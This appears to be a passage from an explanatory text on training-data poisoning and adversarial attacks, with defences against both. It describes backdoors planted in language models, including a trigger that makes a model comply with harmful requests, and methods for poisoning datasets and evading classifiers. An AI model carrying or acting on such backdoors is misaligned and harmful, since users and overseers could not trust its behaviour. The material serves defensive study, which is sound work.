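To poison a model through the web, an attacker needs a dataset to include a page he controls. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that he can do this by taking over web addresses that existing datasets already list. Some datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh, so someone who buys an expired domain can serve different ones. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of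 the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million pictures. New datasets were vulnerable too, because domains could expire during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture succeeded in 60% of trials, and attacks meant to get a harmless picture classed as unsafe for work succeeded in more than 90%.

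Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method, because volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. But language models mostly learn from snapshots of the encyclopedia. At the time of the study, these began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before the snapshot reached it. The snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers reverted it.

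Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison a dataset. They found only one suspicious domain, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. So in 2023 they had shown that datasets could be poisoned this way cheaply, but had no evidence that an attacker had done it. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since gained checks that detect changed files.

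There is less evidence on outsourced labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but few researchers have studied how practical this is. It is also unclear how practical poisoning is for insiders. They have the easiest access, but someone who can edit the training tables might simply approve a fraudulent claim by hand instead.

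Retraining a model on data collected during use can make poisoning worse, even if the attacker plants nothing new. In the refund example, the threshold has moved to 58. Suppose 25 frauds that score 55 now pass, and the company adds them to its training data as legitimate because nobody complained. The mean of the legitimate class rises to about 39 and the threshold to nearly 60, so frauds scoring 59 will pass next month. The company can stop this cycle if it later learns which claims were fraudulent and corrects the labels. That is easier for stolen card payments, where a customer complains, than for refunds, where the only victim is the retailer.

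### How much Tay learned from its users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of poisoning through user feedback, and Cinà and colleagues also classify it this way. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes cases from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, hostile users skewed Tay's training data by using offensive language and a "repeat after me" function.

But a bot that repeats a sentence on command hasn't learned from it. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database searched Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and found that many of the worst were sentences users had told it to repeat, though some of its stranger remarks came unprompted. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the first day. Users of the message board 4chan began baiting Tay at about 11:00, and the blogger found no sign of poisoning in the first few hours. At about 16:50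 one user found the repeat command by accident, and another posted instructions five minutes later.

The blogger at first called this poisoning because he assumed that Tay added the repeated phrases to its store of language. He withdrew the claim after he searched for later tweets that reused the phrases and found none. He did find an offensive reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais that nobody had dictated. He read it as a clumsy sentence generated from a large body of text, which Microsoft could have collected before the release. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the command was a rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. Neither blogger worked from Tay's code, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

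Repetition therefore explains many of Tay's worst tweets, and the evidence that Tay learned from users is weak. Proving that it did would require showing that Tay used a phrase unprompted, that earlier users had planted it, and that it wasn't in the original training data. Microsoft could settle the question with its logs. The cause affects the repair, because a developer can delete a faulty command in minutes, whereas removing something a model has learned may require new data and retraining. Tay does show that hostile users can find a weakness in a public system within hours, but the Gmail and VirusTotal incidents are better examples of poisoning through feedback.

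Exploring Possibility Space quotes another developer's story that looks more like learning. His chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on, and judging by the logs, a single abusive user was responsible. He left it running, and months later it was less racist but still made such remarks occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but the behaviour outlasted the messages that caused it, which wouldn't happen with a repeat command.

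### The 250-document experiment

Research on poisoned language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. Souly and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

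The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs.

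The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

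This seems to conflict with the refund example, where clean data dilute the poison. If the retailer had 10,000 legitimate claims instead of 100, the fraudster's 25 records would move the threshold only from 50 to 50.1. The difference is probably because every legitimate claim pulls the mean back towards 20, whereas ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to respond differently to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

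A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

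The result doesn't show that 250 documents can take over any language model. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that are easy to measure. The researchers don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in a particular situation, would need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they didn't get their documents into anyone else's training data. The exact minimum may not be 250, since they tested no number of documents between 100 and 250.

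### False medical facts without a trigger

A poisoned model can also give wrong answers to everyone. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset used to train language models. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen topic. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers hadn't targeted.

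The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with about 2,000 false articles led to 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that at the same 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The two figures measure different things, because the 4.8% is an increase, while the 7% includes any errors the model would have made without poisoning.

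NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. Like the retailer's accuracy figure, a benchmark score can stay high while the model repeats a false claim about one vaccine. The hospital's account also mentions injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the experiment it describes altered The Pile, not the training data of those commercial products.

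An attacker who plants false statements about vaccines may need more text than one who plants a backdoor, because the training data also contains many true statements that contradict the false ones. But he does not need access to the finished model, because ordinary users will ask the questions that bring out the false answers.

### What carries over to a company's own data

Few companies train a language model from scratch, but many fine-tune one on a few thousand examples. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to ordinary practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with those that contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model behaved normally without the trigger and did about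 as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

So a company can't assume that adding clean examples will neutralize a backdoor. Continued clean training weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but the company's fine-tuning may be the last training its model receives, leaving no later stage to have that effect.

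For conventional classifiers, the share of poisoned data can matter a great deal. With 10,000 legitimate claims, the fraudster would need 2,500 planted records to move the threshold to 58. A small company with 100 claims is much more exposed than a large one, and a new model is most exposed in its first months, when it has little data. Cinà and colleagues call the amount of poison "small" if an attack alters up to 10% of the training set. In a web-scale dataset that would be an enormous number of records, but in a dataset of 500 refund claims it is 50, which a few determined customers could supply.

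Small datasets do give the defender one advantage, because poisoned examples are easier to find by hand. In a set of 5,000 support conversations, 250 poisoned examples make up 5%, and two people could read the whole set in a few weeks. They would probably notice gibberish after a strange phrase, but they would be much less likely to notice correctly labelled records that each look normal, such as the 80 refund claims scoring 56. To catch those, the company would need to know who submitted them and see that they arrived together.

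## Protecting training data and repairing a poisoned model

To spot the 80 planted refund claims, the retailer needs a record of each claim's provenance, including who submitted it and when. Most ways of protecting or repairing a model depend on such a record.

The main official advice on the subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May in an alert, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), addressed to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the guide's advice would also suit a retailer. The agencies give reasons for each practice but no measurements of how many attacks it stops.

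### From the source to the training run

A retailer that may train a model on customers' refund claims first has to decide whether to accept data from this source at all. The NSA and its partners advise using authoritative sources where possible and asking outside suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised. For data crawled from the web, they suggest trusting an item, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. Organisations that can't make such checks should avoid crawled data.

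Approving data sources does little to stop the fraudster, because he is a real customer using an approved channel. Limiting how many training records each customer can contribute would help more. With a limit of two, he would need 13 accounts to plant his 25 records.

Once the claim is in the database, write permissions determine who can change it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends in its *Machine learning principles* that staff get only the access they need and that the system log their changes. It also suggests dividing a dataset so that no labeller can access all of it, in which case a dishonest contractor could flip labels only in his own share.

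A hash, a short code computed from a file, reveals changes that get past the permissions, because altering even one character produces a different code. If the retailer computes a hash when the claim arrives and again before training, a mismatch shows that the claim changed in between. The same check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, if the dataset's curators published a hash for each original. But it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website compressing its pictures again.

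But a hash can't show whether data were false when the company collected them. The fraudster's claims match their hashes from the day he files them. Similarly, if someone makes a bad edit to a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot, the snapshot will match its hash with the bad edit included. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

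Comparing hashes won't reveal tampering if an attacker can replace both a record and its stored hash. The agencies therefore recommend digital signatures, which tie a hash to a key that only one person or system should hold. Whoever revises a record signs the revision, and a ledger that allows additions but no deletions keeps the history. Signatures expose changes made without a valid key and show which key signed each of the others, but an employee with a valid key can still sign a false record.

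Before each training run, the team should save a fixed, numbered snapshot of the data and note which model it produces. The NCSC recommends version-control tools that show who changed what, allow review before a change takes effect, and let the team return to an earlier version. The NSA and its partners advise stopping training and auditing the data if the database fails its certificate check at the start of a run.

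To check labels, a second person relabels a random sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If 25 labels out of 10,000 are wrong, the chance is 14%. Relabeling can't detect clean-label poison at any sample size, because the poisoned examples are labeled correctly.

The last control is a test set that nobody who contributes training data can edit. If that set contains 1,000 confirmed frauds, the refund model would miss about one with its threshold at 50 and about 14 once poisoning has raised the threshold to 58. The team should notice that increase. With only 100 frauds, the poisoned model would miss about one, which could easily be chance. The test would also fail to detect most backdoors.

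As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners say that gradual changes after release are more likely to be natural drift in the data, and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. But an attack by a patient fraudster who files a few claims each week would look like drift.

### Why filters miss some poison

Statistical filters flag records that differ from the rest, but poisoned records can distort the statistics used for that comparison. A common rule removes any record more than three standard deviations from the mean of its class. The retailer's clean legitimate claims have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so a score of 100 is eight standard deviations away. After 25 such records join the 100 clean ones, the mean is 36 and the standard deviation about 33. The planted records are then less than two standard deviations from the mean, so the filter keeps them all.

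The retailer can avoid this by taking the mean and standard deviation from an older, trusted snapshot. The filter then removes every supposedly legitimate claim above 50, including the 80 that score 56. The fraudster can still move the threshold to 58 with claims that score exactly 50, but he needs 115 of them instead of 25, more than four times as many.

Vassilev and colleagues describe another filter, which leaves out a record if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. One claim scoring 100 moves the refund threshold from 50 to about 50.4 and, on a balanced test set, changes accuracy by roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. No realistic test would detect a change that small, and the damage comes from all 25 claims together. Influence functions instead estimate how much each training record contributed to one prediction, so they are most useful once the company has a wrong decision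 to explain.

For neural networks, filters can examine the features that the model computes from each record. The spectral signature method gives every record with a certain label this score:

$$s_i=\big((\varphi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here φ(x_i) is the list of features for record i, μ is the average list for that label, and v is the direction in which the features vary most. Records with a shared trigger often lie far from the others in the same direction, so they get high scores and the team removes them. Activation clustering relies on the same pattern but sorts the records into groups, where the poisoned ones may form their own group.

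If very few records are poisoned, v mostly reflects ordinary differences between honest records, and the poison doesn't stand out. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and that both spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Part of the difficulty, according to a result they cite from Khaddaj and colleagues, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, if claims containing "returned by courier" are nearly always labelled legitimate, the phrase may be a trigger, or couriers may be reliable.

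An imperfect filter may still be worth running on a very large dataset. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents among ten million, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would remove 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, a small loss. The remaining 25 are far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents and have 250 left. NCSC warns that methods for finding poisoned data have mainly been tested in academia, and recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort.

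### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some defences limit the effect of poison without having to find it. One that Vassilev and colleagues list is Deep Partition Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. A hash of each record determines which of, say, 50 parts of the dataset it joins.
2. The company trains a separate model on each part.
3. The 50 models vote on every new input, and the majority decides.

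Each planted record enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 35 models call a claim fraudulent and 15 call it legitimate. Nine planted records can change at most nine votes, leaving a majority of 26 to 24, whereas a tenth could produce a tie. In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the decision is safe against r planted records whenever

$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

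This is a certified defence, meaning that its guarantee is proven, and the guarantee also holds against clean-label poison and backdoors. It applies to one decision at a time, because each claim has its own vote count. It guarantees only that the poison can't change the answer, which may have been wrong even without the poison.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The hash must assign each record independently of the others, and training on the same data must always give the same result, or one new record could affect several models. An attacker who can edit existing records may move a record from one part to another and so affect two models, which reduces the guarantee in the example from nine records to four. The models must also not share anything that the attacker could have poisoned. If all 50 start from the same downloaded model and it contains a backdoor, they may all vote for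 the attacker's chosen answer. The NSA and its partners recommend combining several models because poison may affect only some of them, but that is doubtful if the models all learn from the same data.

Training each model on only 2% of the data lowers accuracy. With 10,000 refund claims of each kind, the thresholds would typically be within half a point of 50, so the retailer would lose almost no accuracy. With 100 of each kind, they would typically be off by about five points, and six or seven of the 50 models would have no fraudulent claims in their training data. Neural networks usually need far more examples than a single threshold does, so splitting the data lowers their accuracy more.

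If training time is proportional to the number of records, training the 50 models takes about as long as training one model on all the records. Once the models are in use, however, every claim requires 50 predictions. Even a unanimous vote protects against only 24 planted records, one fewer than the fraudster used. Resisting 250 planted records would take at least 501 models, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

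### Restoring an earlier version and retraining

Suppose the retailer discovers in June that frauds scoring 55 are getting through. As part of its wider incident response, it should stop automatic retraining and restore the last model it has reason to trust. If it kept April's model and the poisoned records arrived in May, it can return the threshold to 50 within minutes. The next training run will undo the repair unless the team also removes those records.

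To find the poisoned records, the team can start from a fraud that the model approved and trace which training records influenced the decision. Vassilev and colleagues call this poison forensics. *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies influence functions to the same problem. Once the team finds one bad record, it can use the record's provenance to find others from the same account or edit.

Removing most of the poisoned data may not fix the model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), researchers planted a backdoor by adding a few white pixels to 1% of the training images and changing their labels. The backdoor remained even after they deleted 80% of the altered images and retrained the model from scratch. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, that would leave 100 altered images.

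A partial cleanup helps more with the refund threshold. If the retailer finds and removes 20 of the 25 planted records, retraining lowers the threshold from 58 to about 52, because the clean records dilute the effect of the five that remain. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison, which works for the same reason. This is less effective against backdoors in language models, where the proportion of poisoned data matters much less.

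### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, using much less computing than retraining. Researchers developed it largely to satisfy privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on poisoned models under favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training.

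In one experiment the researchers poisoned 1,250 CIFAR-10 images to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows results at the largest budget.

| Repair | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison (the benchmark) | 89.2% |
| Further training of the whole model on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
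| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps that used the poison | 10.0% |

Further training of the whole model nearly matched the benchmark, while three of the repairs did more harm than the attack. One of these left the model guessing among ten classes. But further training usually failed against targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify chosen inputs, even though overall accuracy remained competitive. A team that checks its repair only by measuring accuracy could therefore release a model that still misclassifies the inputs the attacker chose. Reversing the training steps reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier, but not in GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on film reviews. No method consistently worked nearly as well as retraining.

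Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why repairing a poisoned model can fail. Poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary records do, so a limited amount of computation may not be enough to complete the repair. They may also move the weights at right angles to the changes that clean data produce, in which case further training on clean data barely reverses the shift. The researchers tested both explanations on simple linear models, so it is uncertain how far they apply to large networks.

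*MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poison. One method lost accuracy when it had to unlearn 5,000 flipped labels instead of 2,500. Attackers can also target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make deleting it later slow and computationally intensive.

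When the team has found only some of the poison, the results are more encouraging for simple backdoors. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that are unusually important to the known bad records. It removed the white-pixel backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the altered images, probably because the images all shared the same trigger. It also significantly reduced the model's accuracy, and it failed completely when the researchers had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

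### Training a backdoor out of a language model

If the company knows the trigger, it can train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three-word triggers made the models switch language, change the mood of their text, write in capitals or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of the texts in a new training set without changing the words that followed. Twenty training steps were largely enough to remove the backdoor.

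Training for the same number of steps on clean text without triggers, about 84 million tokens based on the paper's batch sizes, left the backdoors working. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly under continued clean training, so the control run may have been too short. A company's brief fine-tuning of a downloaded model may also be too short to remove a backdoor.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, and so did unlearning the trigger for either upper or lower case. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then unlearn them, hoping to remove any that an attacker has planted as well. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed the other kinds. An attacker could use a fixed-sentence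 backdoor, and real attackers' triggers may differ from the researchers' triggers more than the researchers' triggers differed from one another.

Methods that reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model have similar limits. Vassilev and colleagues write that most assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, but newer triggers can move or change with the input. One method of inspecting a model for backdoors requires training thousands of other models for comparison.

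### Repair without provenance

Without provenance, the retailer may not be able to list the bad records. The 80 claims scoring 56 have correct labels, so investigating them again would confirm that they are legitimate. The team could try to learn from a few known examples what the rest look like, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the examples are few and each record is complex. In their experiments, at most 500 altered images were available, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. With provenance, the team could instead find the claims by their shared source.

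If the retailer doesn't know when the planted claims arrived, it can't tell whether April's snapshot is clean, and may have to restore a much older one and lose months of legitimate data. If it overwrote its old snapshots, it has nothing to restore. Several models may have learned from the same table, so the retailer also needs to know which ones used the poisoned version. Otherwise it could repair the refund model but leave in use a model trained on the same claims that sets customers' credit limits.

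Retraining from scratch also requires the original data. A company that deleted its data to save space or meet a privacy rule has to collect new data. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded model probably never had most of the training data, so it has to either rely on the supplier to investigate and retrain or replace the model. The certificate that the NSA and its partners recommend asking for covers only data known to be compromised, so it offers little protection against poison the supplier hasn't found.

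## How adversarial inputs defeat a trained classifier, and what resists them

A fraudster can still fool a retailer's model after the retailer removes every poisoned record. Even a well-trained model makes some errors, and an attacker who can't alter the training data can search for an input that triggers one.

In the notation of the earlier sections, he starts from an input x whose correct label is y, such as a fraudulent claim, and picks a change δ from the set S of changes open to him:

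$$\delta^{*}\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

L is the penalty for the model's error, so the attacker wants it as large as possible. The weights θ stay fixed, so the attacker can test a change just by running the finished model on it. This makes the task much easier than a poisoner's.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose the retailer replaces its single threshold with a linear model, which multiplies each of 100 features of a claim by a weight and adds up the results:

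$$s(x)=\sum_{i}w_i x_i+b$$

A claim with a positive score counts as fraud. If the fraudster changes the features by δ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If each feature may move by at most ε, he does best to move every feature the full distance, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i}|w_i|$$

With 100 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the score falls by 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5. A claim that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1 and passes, although no feature has moved by more than 0.05. If the model had only 10 such weights, the score would fall by 0.05, to 0.35, and the model would still flag the claim.

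Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If the fraudster moved each of the 100 features up or down by 0.05 at random, most changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.05. The claim would get through only if at least 91 of the 100 moves went the right way, a chance of about one in 600 quadrillion. A tester who only adds random noise would therefore conclude that the model is very robust.

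Images give an attacker far more features to work with. Even a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 by 32 pixels, consists of 3,072 numbers.

### Following the gradient

For small changes to an input, a neural network, though nonlinear, behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the error, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input to adjust the input and increase the error. Standard machine learning libraries can compute both gradients.

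The single-step attack in the digit experiment, known as the fast gradient sign method, applies the linear recipe directly:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. But a network curves, so the best direction at the start may not be the best one further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

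$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the correction Π reduces the difference to ε.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended model for comparison. That model correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

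These formulas require the model's weights, but an attacker without them can compute the change on a different model and hope it carries over. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran PGD against publicly available image models and sent the altered pictures to commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get a model to mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content, and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. They deliberately used methods that were about ten years old, and a real attacker could test several versions of a picture and submit only the best. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the attack changes only how the model interprets the picture, and the model answers honestly based on that wrong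 interpretation.

### Changing a file, a claim or a physical object

A limit of 8 levels per pixel makes sense for pictures that must look unchanged to a person. Other attackers face different limits.

| Input | What an attacker can easily change | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| Digital picture | Every pixel, slightly | A person must not notice |
| Program file | Text or unused data added to the file | The program must still run |
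| Refund claim | Wording, timing, amount | The retailer's own records; the claim must still pay |
| Physical object | Stickers, clothing, printed patterns | The change must work from many angles and in different light |

In the linear model, suppose that 90 of the 100 features come from the retailer's own records, such as the age of the account, and the fraudster can't alter them. Suppose also that he can change each of the other ten by 1 instead of 0.05. He can then lower the score by 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.0, twice as much as when he could make small changes to all 100. A model that resists tiny changes to every feature may offer no protection against large changes to a few.

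Claims and programs also consist partly of discrete items, such as words or product codes. The gradient may point towards a value that matches no real word, so the attacker tries real substitutions and keeps those that lower the score. He also cares about how much the claim earns him. A false claim for £20 might pass where one for £400 would not, but it earns him less.

With physical objects, the attacker can't control exactly what the camera records. He looks for one change that works on average over many possible views:

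$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta,t(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

Here t is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting. A change that has to fool the classifier under all of these conditions usually needs to be larger than one applied directly to a digital picture, but an attacker may be able to use a visible sticker if nobody is checking.

### The antivirus program that trusted a video game

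CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 an Australian security firm described how to get past it in a blog post, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). The firm's researchers, who said they were not AI experts, never computed a gradient:

1. They switched on detailed logging and found that the product gave each file a score between −1000 (malicious) and +1000 (benign). A slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.
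2. They worked out how to call the product's own scoring code from a small program, which let them test any file as often as they liked.
3. They found that the model used 7,000 features, and that many of these depended on which pieces of text appeared anywhere in the file.
4. They also found a separate list of a few dozen program families whose verdicts could override the network's. One was an online game, which they later named as Rocket League.
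5. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program and added it to the end of Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to 999.

The added text never ran, so the malware still worked. The researchers later cut the text to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the pieces the model recognised.

Reports of the success rate range from 50% to 100%. Skylight Cyber gives 100% for the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. For a larger set of 384 malicious files, SecurityWeek reports a rate of over 83%, and *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) gives 84%. Both figures would fit 321 or 322 files. Skylight Cyber's own post gives 88.54%, or 340 files, after the researchers added the text several times to each file. This repetition probably explains most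 of the difference.

The 50% figure comes from Cylance's internal testing. It is quoted in the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), which gives the reported rate as about 85%. The gap is too large to be due to chance with 384 files, so Cylance must have used different files, a different method or a different definition of success. Cylance had a commercial reason to prefer a low figure, and Skylight Cyber had a reason to publicise a high one. The dispute matters little for security, because even at a 50% success rate an attacker with two or three malicious programs would probably get one through.

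The list of trusted programs gave the researchers their clue. They considered imitating an entry on it but gave up, because an imitation would have had to match thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They guess that Cylance added the game to the list after false alarms and later retrained the network to recognise it, so the network learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence of a harmless file. The design let text that anyone can add raise a file's score, even when the program never uses that text. If added text could only make a file look more suspicious, this attack would have failed, though the product might have gone on raising false alarms about the game.

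Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the known text but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to evade detection. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition but said it couldn't check the business edition. None of these accounts reports that criminals used the method.

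### Training on the attacker's inputs

Adversarial training is the most successful general defence so far. It applies the worst-case formula of Mądry and colleagues, in which the developer looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even when every input is altered by the most damaging change in S.

For each batch of training examples, the computer first runs an attack such as PGD to find a damaging δ for every example. It then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered examples correctly. A ten-step attack adds about ten rounds of computation to each adjustment, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

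In a linear model, an attacker who can change each input feature by up to ε can always shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours models in which that sum is small. Such a model ignores features that each carry only a little evidence, because together they help the attacker more than they improve classification. Without those features, the model is less accurate on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

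Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and adjusts its ranking when someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8 levels.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
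| Method of Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First on RobustBench (published 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 model first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a slightly better result in 2025, with 74.97% robust and 95.76% ordinary accuracy. They ran that test themselves, and their model isn't on the leaderboard. An attacker can make even the leading model misclassify about 21% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and these are small pictures in only ten classes.

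The best results also depend on far more data than most companies have. The leading model was trained on 300 million synthetic images. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a network trained only on the 50,000 original images reached 77% ordinary accuracy and 57% robust accuracy. A network whose training images were nine-tenths synthetic reached 94% and 74%. A retailer with a few thousand refund claims would need a way to generate realistic new ones before it could expect a similar gain.

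### What adversarial training costs

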